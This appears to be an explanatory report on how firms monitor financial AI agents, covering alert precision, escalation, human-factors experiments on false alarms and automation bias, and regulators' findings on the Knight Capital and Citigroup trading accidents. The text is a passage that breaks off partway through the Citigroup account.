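# Human oversight of financial AI agents: ranking alerts, escalating them and deciding who acts

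## Financial AI agents, alerts and the arithmetic of rare events

A financial AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out steps such as placing orders, granting loans, sending payments or screening transactions, with limited human intervention. Firms usually monitor their agents with other software, which raises an alert when an action looks wrong. Much of the human oversight then depends on who receives the alert, how soon they receive it, what power they have to intervene, and whether they act.

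*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) counts a program as a financial agent if it can initiate or materially shape a transaction under authority that a person or institution has delegated. By this definition, a simple script that can move money may be a financial agent, but a customer-service chatbot that cannot create an obligation is not, however freely it converses.

Gong's test concerns power over money, but an agent counts as an *AI* agent because of how it arrives at its actions. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a conventional trading system, which executes a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, with an agent that receives a goal and generates a course of action at run time, within its tools and permissions. Engineers can list many of the ways a fixed strategy might misfire and write a monitoring rule for each. For an agent,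 they also have to watch for actions that nobody thought to list, and the list goes out of date. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in October 2026 that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

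Older failures, such as Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss, involved conventional automation. Their lessons about who got the alert and who had the power to stop the system probably apply to AI agents better than their lessons about detection.

### Adoption by late 2026

Most financial firms that answered surveys in 2026 had agents, but few let them move money alone. The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. The same share used them to support decisions. Agents executed actions within preset rules at 46% of firms, needed a person's approval for certain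 actions at 22%, and started and executed actions with limited real-time human involvement at 2%. At most 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the following year.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) highlights. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, without which an AI system raises no alerts.

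Similarly, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November.

Figures from other surveys are hard to compare with the British ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says 52% of firms are experimenting with agentic AI, which TechCentral (2026) breaks down into 29% piloting it and 23% further along. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The figures of 2% and 93% can hardly measure the same thing, perhaps because an agent that acts within preset rules may well count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other.

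EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, of whom 21% said they let agents initiate financial transactions, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% said they applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. The survey covered leaders across industries, so these results are not specific to finance.

### The path of an alert

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A fraudster emails new bank details in a supplier's name, the agent accepts them, and at two in the morning it sends the first of five instalments to the fraudster's account.

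The first stage is detection, when a monitoring rule finds that the receiving account doesn't match the supplier's usual one. The system then ranks the alert against the others in the queue and puts it at the top because money is leaving. Delivery is by a phone call to the treasury officer on duty. She acknowledges the alert, which means she confirms under her own name that she has seen it and taken charge of it. She cannot reach the supplier at that hour and decides that waiting is too risky. She acts by suspending the agent's power to pay and asking the bank to recall the first instalment. Finally, she records what she did and why.

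Any of these steps can fail. The system may have no rule that compares account numbers, or it may file the alert in the next day's summary or ring the phone of somebody who left the company in March. Two officers may both see the message and each assume that the other is handling it. The officer may take the new details for genuine, or she may recognise the fraud but have no power to stop the agent. If nobody records why payments were suspended, a colleague who arrives at six may switch the agent back on. In each case the remaining instalments go to the fraudster. Even a perfect detector doesn't protect the company if its alert reaches nobody.

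In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 90% of harmful actions, and ranking, delivery, acknowledgement, decision and action each succeed 95% of the time, independently. The chance that a harmful action gets an effective response is then 0.90 × 0.95⁵, or about 70%. Improving the detector to 99% raises that chance to 77%. Keeping the detector at 90% and improving each of the five later steps to 99% raises it to 86%.

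Escalation is one way to repair the middle of the chain. The alert passes to someone with more authority, either by rule or because the first recipient has not answered. Escalation cannot help if nobody has the means to carry out the decision. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft, counts oversight as meaningful only where people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

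### Urgent, warning and information

Two questions settle how an alert should rank: how soon must someone act, and do the existing limits hold the risk until then?

- An **urgent** alert needs action within minutes, before a loss grows or becomes irreversible. The supplier payments are an example.
- A **warning** needs a human decision within hours or days, while existing limits still contain the risk. An agent that has built a position close to its permitted maximum, and cannot exceed it, belongs here.
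- An **information** alert is a record that needs no immediate action and that people read in summary, such as a list of the week's routine trades.

These definitions do not depend on size, so a small loss that doubles every few minutes is urgent, while a large exposure under a firm cap can wait until morning. The same reading can also fall into different tiers depending on whether a system enforces the limit. Suppose a fund's agent holds 9.5% of the portfolio in one share. If the order system refuses any purchase that would take the holding above 10%, the alert is a warning. If the 10% limit exists only in a policy document and the agent is still buying, the alert is urgent.

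The Board's draft sorts the performance of AI systems differently. Firms set thresholds that mark a result as acceptable, as needing investigation or as a significant issue. They preferably do this before they see the results, though according to the draft this may be harder for agentic AI. These thresholds grade how bad a result looks, but an on-call officer also needs to know how long she has to act, which is one of the main considerations in alarm standards for aviation and industry.

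### Alerts, blocks and approvals

An alert does not stop an action by itself. A hard block does, and the person or agent attempting the action cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning and lets the person proceed after confirming. If the company in the example had refused all payments to accounts less than a day old, the fraudster would have received nothing overnight, even with no one awake to respond. The same rule would also delay payments to a genuine supplier who had just changed banks.

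Soft blocks are designed for a person at the screen. If an AI agent can answer the confirmation prompt itself, the block only adds a step to the agent's routine, so the prompt has to go to a human.

Approval before an action and monitoring after it also differ in what they can prevent. The Board's draft calls it "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves every decision, and suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people intervene periodically or only when necessary. An action that needs approval does not happen until someone says yes. With monitoring, the first harmful payment may already have left when the alert appears, because actions go ahead unless someone stops them. Monitoring therefore suits actions that people can reverse, or harm that builds up over many small steps.

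If a person had to approve every action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would need about 167 hours of review at one minute per action, roughly a full-time job. A reviewer who approves actions all day may also stop checking them. The draft says firms should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. It also proposes narrower controls on agents' transactions: approval by one or two people above a set value, no direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final guidance of 15 October says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

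That leaves most routine actions to monitoring, backed by a "kill switch". The Board uses this term for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual return from autonomous to human operation. A person still has to decide whether to use it, and relies on alerts to make that decision.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of the agent's 10,000 monthly actions are harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, which is good by ordinary standards. It raises 9 true alerts, but it also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which makes about 200 false alarms. It raises no alert for the tenth harmful action, which is called a miss.

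Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Here it is 9 out of 209, or about 4%. In general,

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful), *c* is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. With b = 0.001, c = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the result is 0.043. The base rate does most of the damage. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same detector would reach a precision of about 31%. A firm that makes its agent safer will therefore see the precision of its alerts fall, though the detector has not changed. A vendor's claim of "90% detection, 2% false positives" tells a buyer little about how many alerts will be worth reading until the buyer knows how rare the harm is.

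The people on duty would see 209 alerts a month, or about seven a day including weekends, and roughly one alert in 23 would involve a real problem. If every alert rang a phone at night, the officer in the earlier example would have answered many pointless calls before the one about the supplier.

Many detectors give each action a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. One remedy is to move that threshold. The middle row below repeats the previous example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector at different thresholds.

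| Threshold | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 10 | 0 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 2% | 9 | 1 | about 200 | 4% |
| Higher | 0.2% | 6 | 4 | about 20 | 23% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one catches three more harmful actions but adds 180 false alarms, or 60 for each extra catch. Moving to the lower one catches one more and adds 800 false alarms, which take 200 hours to review at fifteen minutes each. That time may be well spent if the missed action could empty an account, but it clearly isn't if the action is a duplicated £40 payment that the bank will return. No setting in the table removes both kinds of error. To reach even 50% precision while still catching 9 of the 10 harmful actions, the detector could flag at most 9 of the 9,990 harmless ones, about one-twentieth of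 its present rate. Ranking the queue by expected loss helps reviewers reach the costly cases first, but it doesn't remove the false alarms.

The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers treat each alert with the same care whether they get 26 a month or 1,000. Researchers who study warnings distinguish two ways this assumption can fail.

Compliance here means acting when the system raises an alert, not the work of a firm's compliance department. False alarms can reduce compliance because people who have checked many alerts and found nothing have reason to respond to the next one more slowly or not at all.

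Reliance means taking no precaution while the detector raises no alert. It does harm when the detector misses a payment it should have flagged, because a person who has stopped checking the agent's payments has no other way to notice the problem.

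## Experiments on how people respond to automated warnings

Psychologists have studied responses to false alarms since at least the 1980s, mostly with students, pilots and air traffic controllers. In a typical experiment, the participant watches for faults using an imperfect alarm while doing another task. A treasury officer who handles an AI agent's alerts alongside her other work is in a similar position, though real problems are rarer in her job and mistakes cost more. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the kinds of error financial staff might make than to how often they make them.

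### The cry-wolf effect

People comply less with warnings after many false alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments on how warnings lose credibility. In one set-up, three successive warnings told participants that they might receive an electric shock, and they could take protective action at any time within three minutes. Breznitz found that most of those who acted did so immediately after the first warning began. If financial staff behave similarly, repeating an alert to somebody who ignored it may achieve little. Escalation has a better chance of working because it sends the later warning to someone else.

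In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how people's responses change with the share of alarms that are true. They interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task that needed both attention and motor skill. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, a pattern known as probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

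The alarms also had three levels of urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with a high-urgency sound from an aircraft cockpit. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that also tested 138 students, found that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates significantly but modestly. A red label on an urgent alert may help a little, but it probably can't make up for a long run of false alarms.

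The officer in the payments example gets 209 alerts a month, of which nine are real. If she followed the same pattern as the students, she would answer only about nine alerts a month, because about 4% of her alerts are real. If she also could not tell real alerts from false ones before opening them, she would find a real problem once every two or three months, while the detector was flagging nine a month. This is an extrapolation, since the students never faced a system in which fewer than 25% of alarms were true.

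Probability matching is also a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. When 75% are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When 25% are true, ignoring them all is right more often than matching. That makes ignoring them the better strategy if a missed fault does no more harm than a wasted response, but in finance a missed fault usually does much more.

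### When it is rational to ignore an alert

Checking an alert is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where *p* is the alert's precision, *L* is the loss that a response would prevent if the alert is real, and *c* is the cost of checking. If the officer's time costs £60 an hour, a fifteen-minute review costs £15. At a precision of 4.3%, she spends about £350 on reviews for every real problem she finds. Ignoring these alerts makes sense if they concern duplicated £40 payments, but not if they concern £50,000 instalments to a supplier. If both kinds arrive in the same queue with the same sound, she has to open an alert to learn which kind it is, and by then she has already paid part of the cost of checking.

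A person who checks an automated warning has to put other work aside. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, studied this trade-off with a tracking task and a set of images that might contain a threat. An automated aid judged whether each image contained one, and participants could open the images to check. In an experiment with five groups of 25 people, participants' behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be optimal. In the dissertation's later work, participants accepted some loss of accuracy on the images to give more attention to tracking. This raised their total score, though it might look like carelessness to an observer.

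A firm that finds its staff ignoring alerts should therefore examine the alerts before blaming the staff. Reprimands do not change *p*, *L* or *c*, but they may lead people to mark alerts as reviewed more quickly.

### How false alarms and misses affect people

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler examined whether people's compliance with alerts is independent of their reliance on silence. Meyer had proposed the distinction in earlier work. It matters because people's readiness to act on an alert should depend on the detector's precision, while their trust in its silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct.

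These two numbers can differ widely. The payments detector has a precision of about 4%, but it raises no alert on about 9,791 of the agent's actions each month, and only one of those should have been flagged. The absence of an alert is therefore correct 99.99% of the time. An officer who learned from experience alone would have good reason to doubt the detector's alerts and to rely on the absence of one.

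Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, directly tested the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a target centred on a screen while they watched a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge's value left a permitted range. After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a fault occurred in half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

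| Alarm | Faults flagged (of 40) | False alarms | Detection score (d′) | Average time to respond to a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score measures how well people told faults from normal readings, and a score of zero would mean they were guessing. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were less accurate and slower than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm was prone to misses did not differ significantly from students with no alarm.

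Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, and with 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues think the slower students were checking the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone alarm agreed with every alarm that sounded and responded in 0.37 seconds. When their alarm missed a fault, they missed it too in only 5% of cases, because they were watching the gauge themselves.

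More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. Before any alarm sounded in a trial, the group with many false alarms was already worse at the joystick task than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that people in the false-alarm group were glancing at the gauge. One explanation in the paper is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so those who get many false alarms come to distrust the whole system. Another is that the frequent sounds were distracting.

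Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern in eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They compared the same two kinds of alarm, again 60% reliable, in simulated drone flights. Participants were slower to look at the system when it alerted them if their alarm was prone to false alerts. Those with the alarm prone to misses looked away from the ground they were supposed to be surveying.

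It is less clear that false alarms are generally the worse error. Each group in the joystick experiment had only eight people. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, a 2018 paper on simulated baggage screening, found that people responded faster to real targets when the aid was prone to misses, but it found no general asymmetry between the two errors in speed or accuracy. Schuler also reviews a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant, where participants reacted more strongly to small changes in the miss rate than to changes in false alarms.

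The students with the miss-prone alarm could also catch what it missed by looking at the gauge. An officer who is asleep, or who can't see the agent's payments until an alert arrives, can't do that, so a miss is likely to be much more damaging than it was in the laboratory. The experiment therefore gives little reason to raise the threshold on overnight alerts just to spare her some calls.

### The point at which an aid is worse than none

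The minimum reliability for a useful aid is often put at about 70%. This figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon of 35 comparisons between aided and unaided people. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse. On average, aids went from harming performance to improving it at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

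Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a more exact method. They measured the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance, and excluded studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated that the crossover comes when the automation is right 65% of the time, with a wide confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

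The figure may be even less firm than this suggests. Only two of the 12 studies, one of them the joystick experiment, found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossover to estimate.

The table of results in their analysis suggests another reading, that the harm depends on how many tasks people have. In the seven studies where participants only had to watch for the signal, all 19 comparisons favoured the aid, though not always significantly. The harm appeared only where people had several tasks at once. This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of reliability, because the aids in the single-task studies were also mostly more reliable. If the number of tasks matters, a bad alert feed will do more harm to a trader or an on-call engineer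 than to an analyst whose whole job is to review alerts.

In these studies, reliability is the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, including harmless events that trigger no alert, so it also differs from precision. By this measure the payments detector is 98% reliable, far above any proposed minimum, although 96% of its alerts are false. Excluding the harmless events that trigger no alert leaves 210 cases, of which the detector classifies 9 correctly, or about 4%.

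The Federal Aviation Administration's Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, had the same problem. Its reliability was above the crossover range when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of cases in which it correctly gave no warning, and below the range when they counted none of those cases. A vendor who quotes the reliability of a transaction monitor should therefore say which events are in the denominator.

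The analysis found no reliable relation between precision and benefit, so this literature does not give banks a minimum precision for their alerts. In one visual search study, an aid with a precision of 23% improved performance by more than one standard deviation. The alarm that did so much harm in the joystick experiment had a precision of 56%.

People do not seem to find the right level of trust by themselves either. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) warns that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. People may also underuse more reliable aids. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's ability to detect a signal, but earlier studies had shown that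 aided participants fall well short of the best performance the aid's information allows.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, occurs when people accept a system's output without checking it enough. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which volunteers monitored flight instruments, some with a computer aid and some without. Those without the aid missed only 3% of the events they were supposed to catch.

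Whenever the computer failed, the aided volunteers did much worse than those who had only the instruments, even though their instruments still gave correct readings. They responded correctly more often when the computer missed a problem than when it gave them false information. Rein and colleagues list the aid in this experiment as 88% reliable, so an aid can be well above the supposed minimum and still leave people worse off when it is wrong.

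In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues reserve "automation bias" for cases where the system gives wrong advice and "complacency" for cases where people fail to notice that advice is missing. They studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, which is also how a financial firm is likely to encounter the problem. Suppose an AI system that screens the payments agent's instructions has been right for six months, then labels the fraudster's new account "low risk". An officer who approves the payment because of the label shows automation bias. If the screening system instead crashes and she approves payments without noticing that the labels are missing, she shows complacency.

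The same officer can ignore alerts and also be too quick to assume that all is well when there are none. Training that only tells staff to trust the system more, or less, would therefore correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some recent evidence on how people oversee AI agents, though in software rather than finance. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents for professional work, most of them several times a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards.

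Because agent-written code was difficult to review, some developers also took the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. In finance, a reviewer might similarly approve an agent's batch of payments because the total matches the invoices, even though it would also match if one payment were going to a fraudster's account. Interviews can show that such habits exist, but not how many errors people miss as a result.

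### What helps people respond better

The most promising remedy is to let people check an alert quickly. Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, published in 2014 and reviewed by Schuler. The precision of the alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true, and they left many alarms unanswered when precision was low. In the second, they could check, and the number of ignored alarms fell sharply. The improvement persisted in the third, even though checking took more effort. In the fourth, participants had a heavier workload on a concurrent task and ignored alarms again.

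For the supplier payment, this means the alert should show the old and new account details side by side, the date of the change and a phone number for the supplier that did not come from the email. It also means that access to the evidence won't help much if the officer has six other things to do.

Reducing the number of alerts that arrive together should help for the same reason. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1972 study of how a skilled operator responded when seven alarms came up at once. The operator appeared never to use more than four of them, and often used only one. A failing agent can easily set off seven rules at once, for example on order size, speed, concentration and price. If the monitoring system sends seven messages, the person on duty may act on whichever one she happens to open. Grouping them into one alert, with the most serious reading at the top,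 makes her more likely to see that reading first.

Fewer false alarms should also make people act more readily. But in a meta-analysis, Schuler found that as precision rose, people complied more often without checking and looked at the evidence less often. That is a good tradeoff if the response is easy to reverse, such as holding a payment for an hour. If the response is to sell a whole portfolio, the firm may want a check that does not depend on how much the officer trusts the alert.

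In Schuler's experiment, participants who were told how likely an alert was to be true adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn this from experience. Participants got feedback on each trial, so those who weren't told could soon work out the odds for themselves. Stating the likelihood might help more in a job where feedback is slow, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

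The evidence on explanations is mixed. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on wrong AI output when the system expressed uncertainty in words. They also cite another study for the warning that people can misread explanations because of their own biases or superficial features. An explanation can give a reviewer something to check, but it may merely make a wrong recommendation look better supported. In that case, the raw account details help the reviewer more.

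People may also be slow to rely on a warning system after it improves. In a 2022 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, also reviewed by Schuler, participants classified vessels in a maritime simulation with an aid whose reliability switched between 55% and 95%. Participants who started with the less reliable aid were slow to use it more after it improved, while those who started with the more reliable aid cut their use more sharply when it got worse. A bank that repairs a noisy alert system should therefore expect staff to keep treating it as noisy for a while, and should not judge the repair by the first week's response times.

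These participants had many chances to learn. In the joystick experiment, for instance, half of the trials contained a fault, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the response had been right. A payments team may wait weeks to learn whether an alert it closed was a fraud, and may never find out. To supply some of the missing feedback, a firm could insert a few simulated fraudulent payments into the queue each month and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also artificially raise the share of alerts worth opening.

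Such tests would also give the firm its own response rate. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, notes that safety studies in the process industries often assume, without any real justification, that people fail to deal with alarms at a rate of 0.1, or one in ten. Likewise, a bank has no real basis for assuming that its on-call officer will answer 95% of urgent alerts until it has called her a few times in the middle of the night and counted how often she answers.

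## Trading desks: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Regulators investigated two trading accidents and reconstructed which warnings appeared, who received them and what those people did next. Their findings give a more realistic picture of human response than the experiments, though neither accident involved an AI agent. At Knight Capital, a US broker, a faulty update in 2012 made a conventional program send millions of unwanted orders. At Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022, a trader typed a number into the wrong box. Both firms' systems sent accurate warnings in real time, but nobody acted on them soon enough to stop the trading.

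### Knight's faulty update

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split "parent" orders from Knight's other systems into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the accident to code in SMARS called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers.

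Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything then switched Power Peg on, it would send child orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

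### The 97 emails

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading. Between then and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight's staff did not act on the emails before the market opened or use them afterwards to diagnose the fault. The SEC found that Knight had not designed the messages as system alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails went to a group, and no one person was responsible for acknowledging them.

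This is probably not a simple case of alert fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect. The missed server had caused the emails that morning, so none of them was a false alarm. Staff may have learned to ignore such emails because earlier ones had not mattered, but they also had not been told to treat them as warnings.

The wording of the emails can't have helped. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so a reader could have taken "disabled" as good news. A subject line such as "One of eight servers is running old code" would have given the same reader a reason to call someone.

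### Forty-five minutes of trading

After the open, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders with Power Peg and continuously sent child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion in short positions, on which it lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading while the price moved by over 10%.

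Senior staff noticed a problem at the open, when they saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. But positions from several sources ended up in this account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to SMARS, the software that sent orders, so SMARS kept trading after the account passed the limit. If the unwanted positions built up at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit in about one second, too quickly for a person to enforce it by responding to an alert.

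Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, gave staff little help either. It displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it raised no automated alerts. It didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate on the morning of the incident. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies whose profits or losses went outside set limits, but it had not built one for SMARS.

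Knight had no procedure for a serious incident. Its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Assuming the trades came at an even pace, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have prevented about eight-ninths of them. The team could then have looked for the cause without losing money every minute. But disconnecting would also have delayed customers' orders, and SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US listed shares. An engineer is unlikely to make that decision quickly unless someone senior has approved it in advance.

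### The US market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates. A broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

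The SEC found that Knight had violated all of these requirements, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The most important finding for human oversight concerns PMON, which Knight had relied on as a primary risk tool. A screen that people watch cannot prevent an order from entering the market, so PMON could not satisfy the rule's requirement on thresholds.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to look for the gap. In October 2011 one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its reviews under the market access rule, Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

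### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.8 million over the second accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it £33.9 million. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, the PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account of the morning of the accident, a UK bank holiday.

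At 08:47, a trader on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that track share prices, started preparing a basket of European shares to sell. The sale would offset part of the risk from a client's trade, and the trader wanted to begin by selling $58 million of shares.

At 08:48, the Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from Citigroup's own trading desks, handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk because of scheduled leave. The Electronic Execution desk usually monitored orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily watch for suspended orders from internal desks. The Algorithmic Service Desk was already short of staff because Citigroup had failed to fill one post there for a year.

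**08:54.** The tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the order management system. They typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the size before going on, but looked at only one field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

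At 08:56, PTE opened a pop-up listing 711 warning messages. Only 18 lines fitted on the screen, and reading the rest would have meant scrolling through about 39 more screens. The messages concerned both hard and soft blocks. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

PTE also had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million in total, and this basket had triggered it. But the message was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of a basket).

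The hard blocks removed 58 orders. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining 291, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

At 08:56:40, the orders reached CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven because of missing data and closed markets. It began selling the other 284 in small slices, scheduled to last all day. Within six seconds it had raised 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order was above $25 million. Citigroup called these "information" alerts, but by the definitions given earlier they were urgent, since the algorithm was already selling and the loss was growing.

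Over the next ten minutes, the Electronic Execution desk did not escalate the alerts. Within five minutes, an index of continental European shares had fallen just over 4% from the previous day's close. The covering desk answered clients' questions about the fall, rang other trading desks and looked through newswires to find the cause. The Prudential Regulation Authority points out that the monitoring tool already linked the 284 alerts to a single desk and trader. Meanwhile, four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 of the orders, and the covering desk did not raise that with anyone either.

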